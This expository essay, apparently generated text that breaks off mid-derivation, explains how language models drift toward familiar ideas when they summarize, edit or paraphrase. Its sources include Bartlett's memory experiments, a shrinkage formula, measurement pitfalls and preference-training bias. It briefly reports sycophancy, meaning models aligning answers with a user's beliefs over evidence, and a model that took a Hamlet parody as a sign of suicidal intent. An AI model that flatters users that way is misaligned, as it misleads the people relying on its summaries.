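# How language models pull unusual ideas toward familiar ones

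## What happens when a language model restates an idea

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to shorten reports, reword emails, correct essays and develop half-formed ideas. A restatement is any output meant to convey the content of an existing text, such as a summary, a paraphrase, an edit or a message that one model relays to another.

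When a language model restates an idea, it can make obvious errors, such as getting a number wrong or making up a claim. A less obvious error is to replace the author's idea with a more common one, in a restatement that reads well and is nearly right.

Suppose a retired teacher, Ruth, writes a two-page letter to her school board. She wants schools to stop marking homework because parents help with it, so the teacher sees better work than the child could do alone and never finds out which lessons failed. She thinks most children could do more homework. A board member asks a model for a short summary and reads that the author wants to end homework because it stresses children and takes up family time. Many people hold that view, and it is close to Ruth's, but a board that acted on it would end homework, which she opposes.

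### How a model arrives at its words

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in all the text so far (the request, Ruth's letter and whatever part of the summary already exists) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually by a weighted draw that favours likely tokens, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole summary is therefore a product:

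P(summary | letter) = P(w₁ | letter) × P(w₂ | letter, w₁) × P(w₃ | letter, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the tokens in order. Because each factor depends on the tokens before it, early choices affect later ones. Suppose the summary so far reads "The author wants schools to stop", and the model gives "marking", which is what Ruth meant, a probability of 0.7 and "assigning" 0.25. (These numbers are made up, and a strong model with the letter in its input may do much better.) If the model samples "assigning", it has to continue a sentence about assigning homework, and such sentences usually go on to mention tired children. The model can still recover, since the letter remains in its input, but the words it has already written make that less likely.

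The probabilities come mostly from pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text. Each prediction has a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower that loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60 of 100 otherwise identical passages continue with "stress", the model gets the lowest average loss by giving "stress" a probability of 0.6.

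This is how a model picks up grammar, facts and the standard arguments about homework. It also learns to use the preceding text, because real text often contains quotations, recurring names and long arguments, and a model that ignored them would predict badly. So pretraining teaches a model both what people usually write about homework and how to follow a writer who disagrees with them. Finding out which has more influence on a given summary requires testing.

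After pretraining alone, a model only continues text, so given Ruth's letter, it might produce a second letter. Preference training, the next stage, adjusts the model to produce answers that people like. In a common version, raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. This training is much of why a model writes two sentences when asked for two, and why its prose is clear and polite. It also makes the model's answers depend on what raters notice, and a rater who has only skimmed Ruth's letter may well like the summary about stress.

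### Why a summary requires choices

Suppose the letter has 800 words and the summary has room for 40. The summarizer has to decide which reasons support the conclusion and which remarks are asides. Ruth's comment that children could do more homework separates her most clearly from the usual critics of homework, but it looks like an aside. A summarizer who drops it loses the best clue to what she means.

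Even a paraphrase that keeps every point has to change some words. Replacing "stop marking homework" with "stop grading homework" preserves the meaning, but replacing it with "move away from homework" changes it.

A language model can change an idea even when it is asked only to correct grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student reasoned that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed the "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new premise argues against. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a substantial change,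 so it isn't evidence of how often such changes happen.

When a text can be read in more than one way, readers and language models tend to rely on what they expected before looking at it. This expectation is called a prior. If 90 of every 100 letters against homework complain about stress, a clerk will expect the next one to do the same. This expectation is sensible because it lets the clerk read quickly and usually be right, but Ruth's letter is one of the exceptions. A language model's prior is roughly what it would write about such a letter if it knew only the topic.

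A prototype is the most typical member of a category. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and the complaint about stress is the typical argument against homework. The idea with the highest prior is usually the prototype, but priors change with circumstances. A clerk who knows that Ruth spent her career designing tests will expect her argument to be about measurement, even though the typical argument is still about stress.

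### Bartlett's retold story

People also replace strange material with familiar material, and psychologists studied this long before language models existed. The best-known work is by Frederic Bartlett, who began his experiments at Cambridge in 1913 and published them in *Remembering* (1932). Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, writes that Bartlett first presented them as a study of "conventionalization", an anthropological term for how foreign customs and designs drift toward familiar patterns when a new group adopts them. Bartlett modeled his experiments partly on those of the French psychologist Jean Philippe, who in 1897 asked people to handle a small object with their eyes closed and then draw it every month or two. In some series, the drawings lost the object's particular features and came to look like a general example of its type.

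Bartlett's most famous material was "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that the anthropologist Franz Boas recorded from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe take one of them to a battle, where he hears them say that he has been hit, though he does not feel sick. He decides that they are ghosts, goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Bartlett wanted the story because its events do not connect in the way an English reader expects.

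In the method he called serial reproduction, a participant read the story twice at normal speed, waited about 15 minutes and wrote it down from memory. The next participant read that version instead of the original and wrote it down after 15 to 30 minutes, and so on. Wagoner reprints nine successive versions of the ending from one such series. The vague "something black" starts as a black thing that rushes from the man's mouth. By the fourth version it is his soul, which "fled black from his mouth", and in the fifth the blackness is gone. In the sixth his spirit flees, a phrase that any English reader of the time would have found ordinary. By the ninth there is no mention of a spirit when the man dies.

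*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) sums up Bartlett's results as two processes: people lost detail, and they fitted what was left to what they already knew. Both also appeared when Bartlett had the same person retell the story several times. More than half of these participants had changed "canoes" to "boats" by their second attempt, and hunting seals often became fishing. One participant decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story much easier to follow.

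Bartlett also used argumentative passages, which are closer than folk tales to Ruth's letter to the school board. People tended to add explanatory links when they retold stories, but Wagoner reports that they dropped such links from arguments and reduced the arguments to bare statements of conventional opinion. Sometimes they reversed the conclusion. Ruth's position depends on an explanatory link. She argues that schools should stop marking homework because parents' help hides what children have not learned. Without that reason, her position looks like ordinary opposition to homework.

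Retelling sometimes added detail. In one series of drawings, an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl gained a tail, whiskers and a ribbon with a bow until it became a black cat. So a restatement can be longer and more detailed than the original and still be more conventional.

Later psychologists have criticized Bartlett for using almost no statistics and for publishing examples that he had selected. He himself thought that the experimental conditions strongly favoured shortening. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, also object to the textbook lesson that memory is always unreliable, because Bartlett recorded some strikingly accurate recall, including a woman who could still produce two of the story's proper names ten years later. On their reading, his theory predicts change mainly for material that does not fit what people already know but can be made to fit. If something similar holds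 for models, a position very close to a famous one is more likely to be changed than a position that resembles nothing familiar, because it can easily turn into the famous one.

Bartlett's participants had put the story away before they wrote, while a language model normally has the full text in its input. Forgetting therefore explains much of how the participants changed the story, but much less of what goes wrong in a bad summary of Ruth's letter. Both people and models still have to select what to include, and both tend to read new things as instances of old ones.

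### From serial reproduction to the transmission chain

Researchers now call Bartlett's method a transmission chain. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compares it to the game of broken telephone. The first participant receives the original, every later participant receives only the previous one's output, and the researcher tracks what changes. Modern studies usually start several chains from the same original. The typical design that Mesoudi and Whiten describe has four chains of four people. If one chain turns an owl into a cat, one person's slip could explain it, but that explanation is weak if all four chains drift in the same direction.

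Several psychologists took up the method in the two decades after *Remembering* and largely confirmed the book's findings. It then fell out of favour until around 2000, when researchers began using it again, this time with controlled materials and statistics. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes one of these later studies, in which the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima wrote a story with some details that fitted gender stereotypes and others that went against them. The first and second people in each chain still passed on the details that went against the stereotypes, but over the full chain the story moved toward the stereotypes. This matters for testing language models, because a test that stopped after one retelling could have missed the shift.

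However, Mesoudi and Whiten cite a 2001 experiment by Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof in which ideas that broke a few common intuitions about how the world works survived retelling better than ordinary ones. A ghost that walks through walls, for example, is easy to remember because it is striking. Ruth's point about marking is unusual but not striking, so it lacks this advantage.

Critics also complain that a single line of people is unrealistic, because most of us learn about things from several sources. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* grants this but defends the simple design as a way to isolate the effect of one variable at a time. The complaint applies to the school board, whose members could read the letter themselves.

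Serial reproduction now has a mathematical theory, iterated learning, which *How memory biases affect information transmission* uses to analyze it. Researchers have also begun to replace participants with AI systems. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, using chains that plan, write and revise stories.

### Why the question matters now

A language model that misreads text can affect far more people than a clerk who misreads one school board's letters. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026, according to OpenAI's head of consumer products, whose figure appears in IT之家's Chinese technology news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Many of them want help with text. Writing makes up about 40 percent of work-related conversations in the OpenAI usage data that *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses for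 comparison.

In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified about 175,000 prompts that people sent to Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot Chat, during one week in February 2026. Almost a quarter asked it to edit text. The sample leaves out requests that people make inside Office programs, such as asking for a summary of an email thread in Outlook, so it misses some of the restating that Copilot does.

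Edits and summaries carry different risks. If Ruth asks a model to polish her letter, she reads the result and can object to a change if she notices it. If the board's clerk asks for a summary of 300 letters, the letter writers will probably never see it, and its readers have not seen the letters.

Models also increasingly pass text to other models. Li and colleagues describe newer writing systems that split a job into subtasks and have AI agents carry them out in sequence. In Ruth's case, one model might tidy the letter, a second might condense it along with the other 299, and a third might turn the digest into an item for the board's agenda. If the second model writes that she objects to the stress of homework, the third model's input won't mention marking, and it could give the board the wrong argument even if it restates the digest perfectly.

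## What counts as a pull toward the familiar

A pull is a systematic shift in a model's restatements away from the originals and toward the model's prior, which is what it would have written without seeing them. A single bad summary of Ruth's letter can't establish a pull, because any summarizer makes mistakes. The evidence has to come from many restatements whose errors consistently go in that direction.

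### A one-step model

To measure a shift, a researcher needs a scale. Suppose she asks readers of Ruth's letter how many minutes of homework its author would want a ten-year-old to do each night, and they answer 60. She then has the model write its own letters criticizing homework, without showing it Ruth's, and for these the readers' answers average 10. A simple formula predicts what readers of a summary will answer:

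x′ = m + w(x − m)

In this formula, x is the original's position, m is the model's default, x′ is the restatement's position, and w is the share of the original's deviation from the default that the restatement keeps. If w is 0.6, then x′ = 10 + 0.6 × (60 − 10) = 40, and readers of the summary think Ruth wants 20 minutes less homework than she does. The summary matches her position if w is 1 and gives the default, whatever she wrote, if w is 0.

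If another parent wants no homework at all, the same w gives 10 + 0.6 × (0 − 10) = 4, so the summary raises this parent's figure from 0 to 4 minutes, while it lowers Ruth's from 60 to 40. Movement toward the default from both sides distinguishes a pull from a one-way push, such as a habit of making every author sound 20 minutes more hostile to homework. We could not distinguish them from Ruth's letter alone, because either would take her from 60 to 40. A good test therefore includes originals on both sides of the default.

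The formula comes from research on memory. Xu, Hemmer and Zhang (2024), in *Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory*, describe a model that Huttenlocher and colleagues published in 2000. Someone who sees a robin with an orange-red breast may later remember it as plain red, because memory blends a blurry trace of that robin with the average for the category. In the notation above, the model sets

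w = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_T²)

where σ_c² is how much members of the category vary and σ_T² is how noisy the memory is. With a category variance of 6 and a noise variance of 4, w is 0.6. A sharper memory brings w closer to 1. Blending of this kind makes the average error as small as possible, so it is a sensible way to use a bad memory.

In practice, w can vary between items. Xu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people had to remember where pictures appeared, and their errors leaned toward the centre of the category more for typical members than for atypical ones. They explain this by saying that people also judge whether an item belongs to the category at all, so they don't average a penguin in with the robins. This fits Ost and Costall's reading of Bartlett, and it suggests that a letter demanding that schools grade the parents might change less in a summary than Ruth's would.

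The default m belongs to a particular model doing a particular job, because a model's output depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and later training as well as on internet text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the slogan that a model gives "the average of the internet". One way to calculate m, used in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), is to score the possible continuations of a prompt and average the scores, weighted by probability. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the default was a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Opening the story with a male nurse produced more same-sex relationships, so a few words of input had changed the default.

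An average can also fail to match anything the model would write. If half of its own letters are in favor of no homework and half are in favor of 20 minutes, m is 10, but no letter is in favor of 10. Then the researcher should look at the whole spread of the model's letters, because a summary might drift toward either group.

Some defaults are very narrow. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers and got only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. This isn't a pull, because the models had no original to restate and Euclid's proof is correct. It would be a pull if a student asked a model to tidy up an unusual proof and the model returned Euclid's instead.

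### Other ways a restatement can differ

Random error has no consistent direction. If ten summaries of Ruth's letter put her at anywhere from 40 to 80 minutes but average 60, w is still 1, even though most of them are wrong. Averaging over more summaries reduces random error but not a pull.

Any summary has to leave material out. Suppose a letter makes five common points and five unusual ones, all equally important to its argument, and the summary has room for four. If the model chose without regard to familiarity, it would keep about two of each on average. If it keeps four common points in letter after letter, it is pulling the summaries toward the familiar.

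A restatement can change the style of a text without changing its ideas. Fidelity is the degree to which a restatement keeps the original's claims, stance, certainty and attributions, and a stiff, formal version of Ruth's letter could keep all of them. But some changes of style also change the content. If Ruth describes a pupil whose father did his fractions for him, a model that cuts this story to make the letter sound more professional also cuts her evidence.

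*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy, or flattery, as aligning responses with the user's beliefs rather than with the evidence. To distinguish flattery from a pull toward the familiar, a researcher can keep Ruth's letter fixed and vary what the board member tells the model about his views. If the summary changes to match his views, that is flattery. If it drifts to the complaint about stress whatever he says, flattery can't explain the drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a similar result from simulated debates, where models tended to return to their own biases whichever perspective they had been told to take.

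Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out what it means. They describe two losses: a user who asks what "privacy" means may never hear of the other accounts of it, and a borderline case may get a firm label that hides how borderline it was. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. A yes or no on whether the Bible contains such depictions would hide that the answer depends on how one reads the law.

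Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. Their concept, ambiguity collapse, differs from a pull in two ways. First, a pull can affect text that is already clear, such as Ruth's letter. Second, ambiguity collapse doesn't have to go in a common direction. They discuss a study in which separately trained models often reached different verdicts when applying the same rule. Ambiguity collapse is also a pull when a model keeps choosing the most common reading of an open term.

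Steelmanning means replacing a person's argument with one that the person restating it finds stronger. This can help in conversation. If Ruth writes that all parents help with homework, a colleague might suggest "many parents", and Ruth can accept the correction or explain that she meant all of them. Offering a better version is often friendlier than making her find the flaw, and it can end a dispute that was only about wording. But if the colleague makes the same change in a summary for the board, Ruth has no chance to reply, and the board will take the improved argument as hers.

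A steelman can also be less familiar than the original, for instance if the model defends Ruth's proposal with an obscure result from statistics. That would lower fidelity without being a pull toward the familiar. But often the stronger argument will be the standard one, because many people have spent years improving it. A restater who doesn't share Ruth's background may also find her real argument weak simply because it is unfamiliar.

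### Four hard cases

Suppose Ruth writes that homework should be "honest" and explains that she means it should show what a child can do alone. A summary reports that she wants children to be honest about their homework. This counts as a pull toward the familiar because the summary keeps her word but gives it its ordinary meaning, which changes her claim. If she had never explained the word, it would be less clear whether the summary or her wording was to blame, and ambiguity collapse would be the better description.

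Removing a hedge always lowers fidelity, but it is not necessarily a pull toward the familiar. In an example from Belem and colleagues, a radiology report gives lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a paraphrase states it as the cause. A pull toward a familiar level of certainty would also make confident sentences less certain. When five models rewrote scientific findings, four of them raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the least certain originals and lowered that of 20 to 50 percent of the most certain. This fits a pull, but some of the movement would happen anyway, because a sentence at the top of a scale can only go down. Two of the models also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already confident, which looks more like a push toward certainty. Movement in both directions is clearer in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), where hedged texts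 became more assertive and assertive texts became less so over 100 rewrites.

A confused argument is harder to place on the scale because it has no single position. Imagine that Ruth asks teachers to read every assignment and, a page later, to stop collecting them. A summary that leaves out one request makes her seem more coherent than she was, and the board would probably want to know about the contradiction. The omission is also a pull toward the familiar if it comes from the model's default rather than the letter's context. To test this, a researcher could write two letters with the same contradiction, with context that favours reading the assignments in one and not collecting them in the other. If the model leaves out the same request both times, it is probably relying on its default.

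Authors would accept some simplifications. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from several technical fields preferred a model's simplified version for ease of understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The simplified versions lost some precision because the model replaced terms such as "NP-hard" with generic paraphrases. An author writing for the public might welcome this shift toward the familiar, but a mathematician would need the exact term. Whether the shift matters depends on what the reader needs, so the definition of a pull has to describe a direction without assuming harm.

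### How to measure a shift

The easiest measure to compute is embedding distance. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content should get similar lists. The distance between two lists estimates how much the texts differ in meaning, but wording, length and topic all affect it.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested this with 8,327 short passages. Each was paired with a wordier rewrite that kept the facts and a near copy that changed one fact, such as replacing magnesium with beryllium. A small general-purpose embedding model rated the near copy as more similar to the original than the rewrite in 99.58 percent of cases. The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, which made the test harder, but the near copies also scored higher on average among the shortest rewrites. Even after Adeola trained the model specifically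 for this task, it ranked the near copy first about 70 percent of the time. Negation causes a similar problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a pair of long, nearly identical sentences whose similarity rose from 0.96 to 0.98 when one of them was negated. Changing "stop marking homework" to "stop assigning homework" might therefore barely affect the similarity score, while a faithful summary in different words could lower it a lot.

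Embedding distance is more informative with a good comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues compared how models and students revised the same essays after the same expert feedback. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, so revision alone doesn't explain the shift. A shared prose style could explain part of it, since the models also cut pronouns and added adjectives.

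A more direct method is to list the elements of the original and count how many remain. For Ruth, the list would include the proposal to stop marking, the parents' help, the teacher's ignorance of which lessons failed, and the remark that children could do more. The count shows which elements were lost and lets a researcher compare how often common and unusual ones remain. But someone has to judge whether each element is still there, and researchers often use another model to do this.

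In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. Then he had the surrounding sentences reworded, kept the altered sentence word for word, and asked again. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages before the rewording and 60 of 77 after it. In one case it mentioned a "minor" shift from "often" to "always" but still approved the passage. When told to check qualifications, frequency, scope and similar points, it approved only 1 of 78. Many of the rewrites probably contained other small changes too, which makes the approvals look worse. It is better to ask a model judge about specific elements than to ask whether the meaning is the same.

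Even a perfect list can miss a change in the overall meaning. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes reports that present mixed evidence as a firm conclusion, even though the sources support each separate claim.

Human judges disagree about this too. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers compared claims with their rewrites, with the changed words highlighted. One found a change of meaning in 4.7 percent of cases and another in 32.7 percent. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, and agreement was also weak, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such studies need several raters per text, and small differences between models may mean little.

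Stance labels classify texts as for, against or neutral. They are easy to understand and can catch a reversed conclusion. But they would miss what happened to Ruth, because her letter and the summary about stress could both be labeled "critical of homework". The neutral label can also group together authors who weighed both sides, authors who couldn't decide and authors whose view fits neither side.

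Although an author knows best what she meant, she can miss changes to her text or like a version that no longer represents her. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model to write an essay found it less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote unaided found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. An author may also adopt the model's version as her own opinion. A safer test is to ask Ruth some questions before she sees any summary, including how much homework she wants and why, and then ask the same questions of readers who have seen only the summary. If their answers match hers, the summary has preserved her view.

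### Why unusual texts can look less unusual the second time

A researcher looking for a pull will naturally choose unusual texts, and this can create the appearance of a pull where there is none, through regression to the mean. Any score contains some error, so among 300 letters, the 20 that score highest for unusualness will include some that are very unusual and some that the scorer happened to overrate. If the scorer rates those 20 again, most of the overrating disappears and the average falls, even though the letters haven't changed.

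*The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) shows how convincing the illusion can be. Yu and Chen had 13 students rate 280 faces for attractiveness from 1 to 8. After each rating, they told the student that the average rating of 200 other people was on the screen, hidden behind a black box. The number was actually chosen by a computer, and was equal to the student's rating or up to three points away. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and a standard analysis showed that their ratings had moved toward the group's, which they had never seen. Faces with low first ratings were more likely to get a higher "group" number, and low ratings tend to rise the second time anyway. When the analysis controlled for the first rating, the effect disappeared.

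For selected letters, the expected second score is roughly

average of all letters + r × (first score − average of all letters)

where r is the reliability of the scoring, the correlation between two independent scorings of the same texts. This has the same form as the one-step model, with r in the place of w, so a noisy measure can pass for a pull. Say that all 300 letters average 30, the chosen 20 average 80, and r is 0.8. Scoring the unchanged letters again should give about 70. If the model's summaries score 62, the apparent fall is 18 points, but only 8 of them need an explanation.

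The basic control is to choose the letters using one set of scores, then have new raters score both the originals and the restatements without knowing which is which. Yu and Chen also recommend using a control group, matching items on their first scores, or including the first score in the analysis. If the scorer is a program, scoring an exact copy again won't help, because the program may repeat its mistake. A faithful paraphrase by a person is a better control, because errors that depended on the original wording can disappear when the wording changes. If the model's restatements lose more than the human paraphrases do, the extra loss is evidence of a pull.

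### The argument the evidence has to support

The worry about language models and unusual ideas goes well beyond one bad summary. Written out, it has six steps:

1. One restatement shifts meaning toward the model's default.
2. Repeated restatement adds to the shift.
3. Different models share much the same default.
4. People adopt the results, by signing edited letters or acting on summaries.
5. As a result, collective diversity falls, meaning that the texts or ideas of a whole group differ less from one another.
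6. Minority values, meaning values that few people in the group hold, are misreported.

Step 1 doesn't guarantee step 2. If w stays at 0.6, a second summary lowers Ruth's figure from 40 minutes to 28. But a model might change its own prose very little, and then nearly all the damage would come from the first restatement.

Step 3 matters because models with different defaults would pull people in different directions. Suppose a second model has a default of 90 minutes and the same w. It would raise Ruth's number to 72, while the first model lowers it to 40. Both summaries would be wrong, but letters passing through the two models would not all converge on one view. Step 4 depends on people, who can reject an edit or read the original.

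Collective diversity might not fall even if the first four steps are true. Models may help people who would otherwise have stayed silent to write letters, and those letters could add more variety than the pull removes. Step 5 therefore needs separate evidence from the ideas of whole groups.

Step 6 requires much less, since a single summary from one model is enough to misreport Ruth if a school board relies on it. The one-step model also suggests that rare views are shifted further, because the size of the shift is (1 − w) times the view's distance from the default. With w at 0.6, Ruth's view moves 20 minutes toward the default, while that of a parent who wants 15 minutes of homework moves only 2. Very strange views may be an exception, if models treat them as the people in the memory experiments treated atypical items.

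## Why a model might favour the familiar version

A model summarising Ruth's letter can go wrong in two ways. It may misread the letter as a complaint about stress, or it may understand her but still write what summaries of such letters usually say. The board gets the same bad summary either way, but the remedies differ, because advice about wording won't help a model that has misunderstood her.

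To help tell a reading error from a writing error, a researcher can give the model the letter and ask whether its author thinks children could do more homework. If the model answers yes but its summary says that homework overloads children, the error probably arose in the writing. If it answers no, it misread the letter. The test is imperfect because the question points the model to a remark it might otherwise have overlooked. A model also has no separate reading stage that ends before the writing begins, so "reading" here means what the model can work out from the text when asked.

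### Reading the usual thing into a text

In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 236 questions about language and literature. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions and ideal answers, and experts graded the models' answers against the ideal ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5, received 72 percent of the available marks. Models repeatedly offered a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording, and they often missed changes to well-known passages. In one question, an argument went from a premise about the past to a conclusion about the future. Most models got partial credit, typically because they recognized the standard logical pattern but did not explain the change of tense.

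Another question presented Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot and asked what effect the new style had. All 17 answers scored zero. A model could notice the change and still fail to explain the parody, so the scores alone don't prove misreading. GPT-5.6 Sol misread the passage in a different way, taking it as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offering crisis advice.

Some of the errors also had no common direction. In one dialogue, a speaker announces a lot of backstory and the other replies, "Drop the lore man", which could mean either "tell me" or "leave it out". DeepSeek R1 chose "leave it out" and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "tell me", so both collapsed the ambiguity, but without a shared pull toward one meaning.

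To show that familiarity causes misreading, a researcher needs pairs of texts that differ only in the unusual detail. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues made 30 such pairs for *The Riddle Riddle* (2026). In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 84.9 percent of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5 percent correctly, compared with 50.5 percent of the originals. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

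The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of each real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General weakness at reasoning doesn't easily explain this, because it should hurt performance on both versions.

No model in this experiment used extended reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Extended reasoning might help models catch many of these errors, but it can also lead them to explain the unusual detail away. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that the population would stay the same. The reasoning model dismissed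 this as trivial, treated the rabbits as only "temporarily infertile" and returned to the usual puzzle. This is a single example from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

### Familiar arguments and familiar facts

Ruth's letter is an argument, so a study of arguments is closer to her case than artificial riddles are. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, had models label sentences from online debates as supporting a proposal, opposing it or doing neither. In about 1,146 of the errors they examined, the model added context that was common in public debate but missing from the sentence. In another 685, it found a meaning that the text did not support. For example, one model classed "Some abortions happen because of societal pressures" as an argument in favour of abortion, although the sentence is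 an implicit criticism of it.

Models tended to misread neutral sentences as opposing the death penalty, but as supporting the legalization of marijuana. Sentences that supported the death penalty accounted for 37.7 percent of gpt-oss-120b's errors on that topic, and sentences that opposed it accounted for 21.2 percent. The collection has more than twice as many opposing sentences as supporting ones, so chance alone would have produced the opposite imbalance. An assumption that people oppose the death penalty seems to have led the model to misread some supporting sentences as opposing it.

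However, there are three reasons not to make too much of this study. One of its four prompts asked the model to judge the sentence "in the context of the ongoing public debate", which invites outside context. The human labels were also debatable. An annotator reviewed 442 sentences on abortion where GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the original label and found 46.4 percent borderline, but still counted 80 percent of the 442 as real errors by the model. Finally, the most common problem, with about 6,876 cases, had no obvious connection to familiarity. Models mishandled sentences with words like "but" and "although", often by taking the first half as the main point. A model could misread Ruth in the same way if she wrote, "Homework tires some children, but most could do more."

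Evidence on simple facts, however, suggests that models don't generally favour their stored knowledge over the text in front of them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put a sentence giving a wrong answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent.

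They did fall when the model had given its own answer before seeing a source that disagreed. In those cases, Claude followed the source 85.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 percent, and all five models followed it less often when the fact was famous. The study did not test letters, but its results suggest that a board member who asks a model why people oppose homework before pasting in Ruth's letter may be making a misreading more likely.

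Models accept a false sentence about a film director but miss a changed word in a riddle. One likely reason is that the sentence about the director states the answer outright, while the altered riddle is almost identical to the original. Jeripity Venkata makes a similar point about a 2021 experiment in which researchers swapped one name in a passage and left the rest consistent with the true answer. Those much older models kept to their stored answer about 47 percent of the time.

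Ruth's letter is more like the riddle. Most of it is about parents, evenings and homework, like the usual complaint, and only a few sentences show that she means something else.

Research on models' internal representations suggests how this could happen. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that differently worded prompts about one subject produce similar representations partway through a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the representations of a question about Gandalf and a question about Mount Doom are close together and far from those of questions about Star Wars. If letters against homework cluster in the same way, the features they share might outweigh what is particular to Ruth's. But a model can still answer the two Tolkien questions differently, so it must keep the details somewhere. Nobody has shown that this clustering causes bad summaries.

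### From a correct reading to a familiar sentence

A model can also have the right information and not act on it. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that is told a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. The model gives the correct probability when asked for it, but produces heads at some other rate when asked to flip the coin. They see a similar mismatch in open-ended writing, where models put too much probability on the most typical answers and too little on less common ones that are just as good. They also cite research in which each stage of training after pretraining reduced the variety of a model's output.

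Pretraining alone would give a familiar wording about as much probability as its frequency in the training text warrants. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why preference training would raise that probability further. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge easily read text to be truer and better. If raters do this when they compare answers, their scores include a bonus for typical text, which the researchers call typicality bias.

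Let p(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to an answer y. It can serve as a measure of how typical the answer is. Let U(y) be how well the answer does its job, and let a be the size of the raters' bonus. Then the score is

score(y) = U(y) + a × log p(y)

Preference training looks for new probabilities q(y) that earn a high average score. It usually also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, which stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far q has moved from p. The best compromise has a known form:

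q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(score(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that we divide by the total at the end, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional β points of score multiplies an answer's probability by about 2.7. If we put in the score and use the fact that exp(a × log p / β) is p to the power a/β, we get

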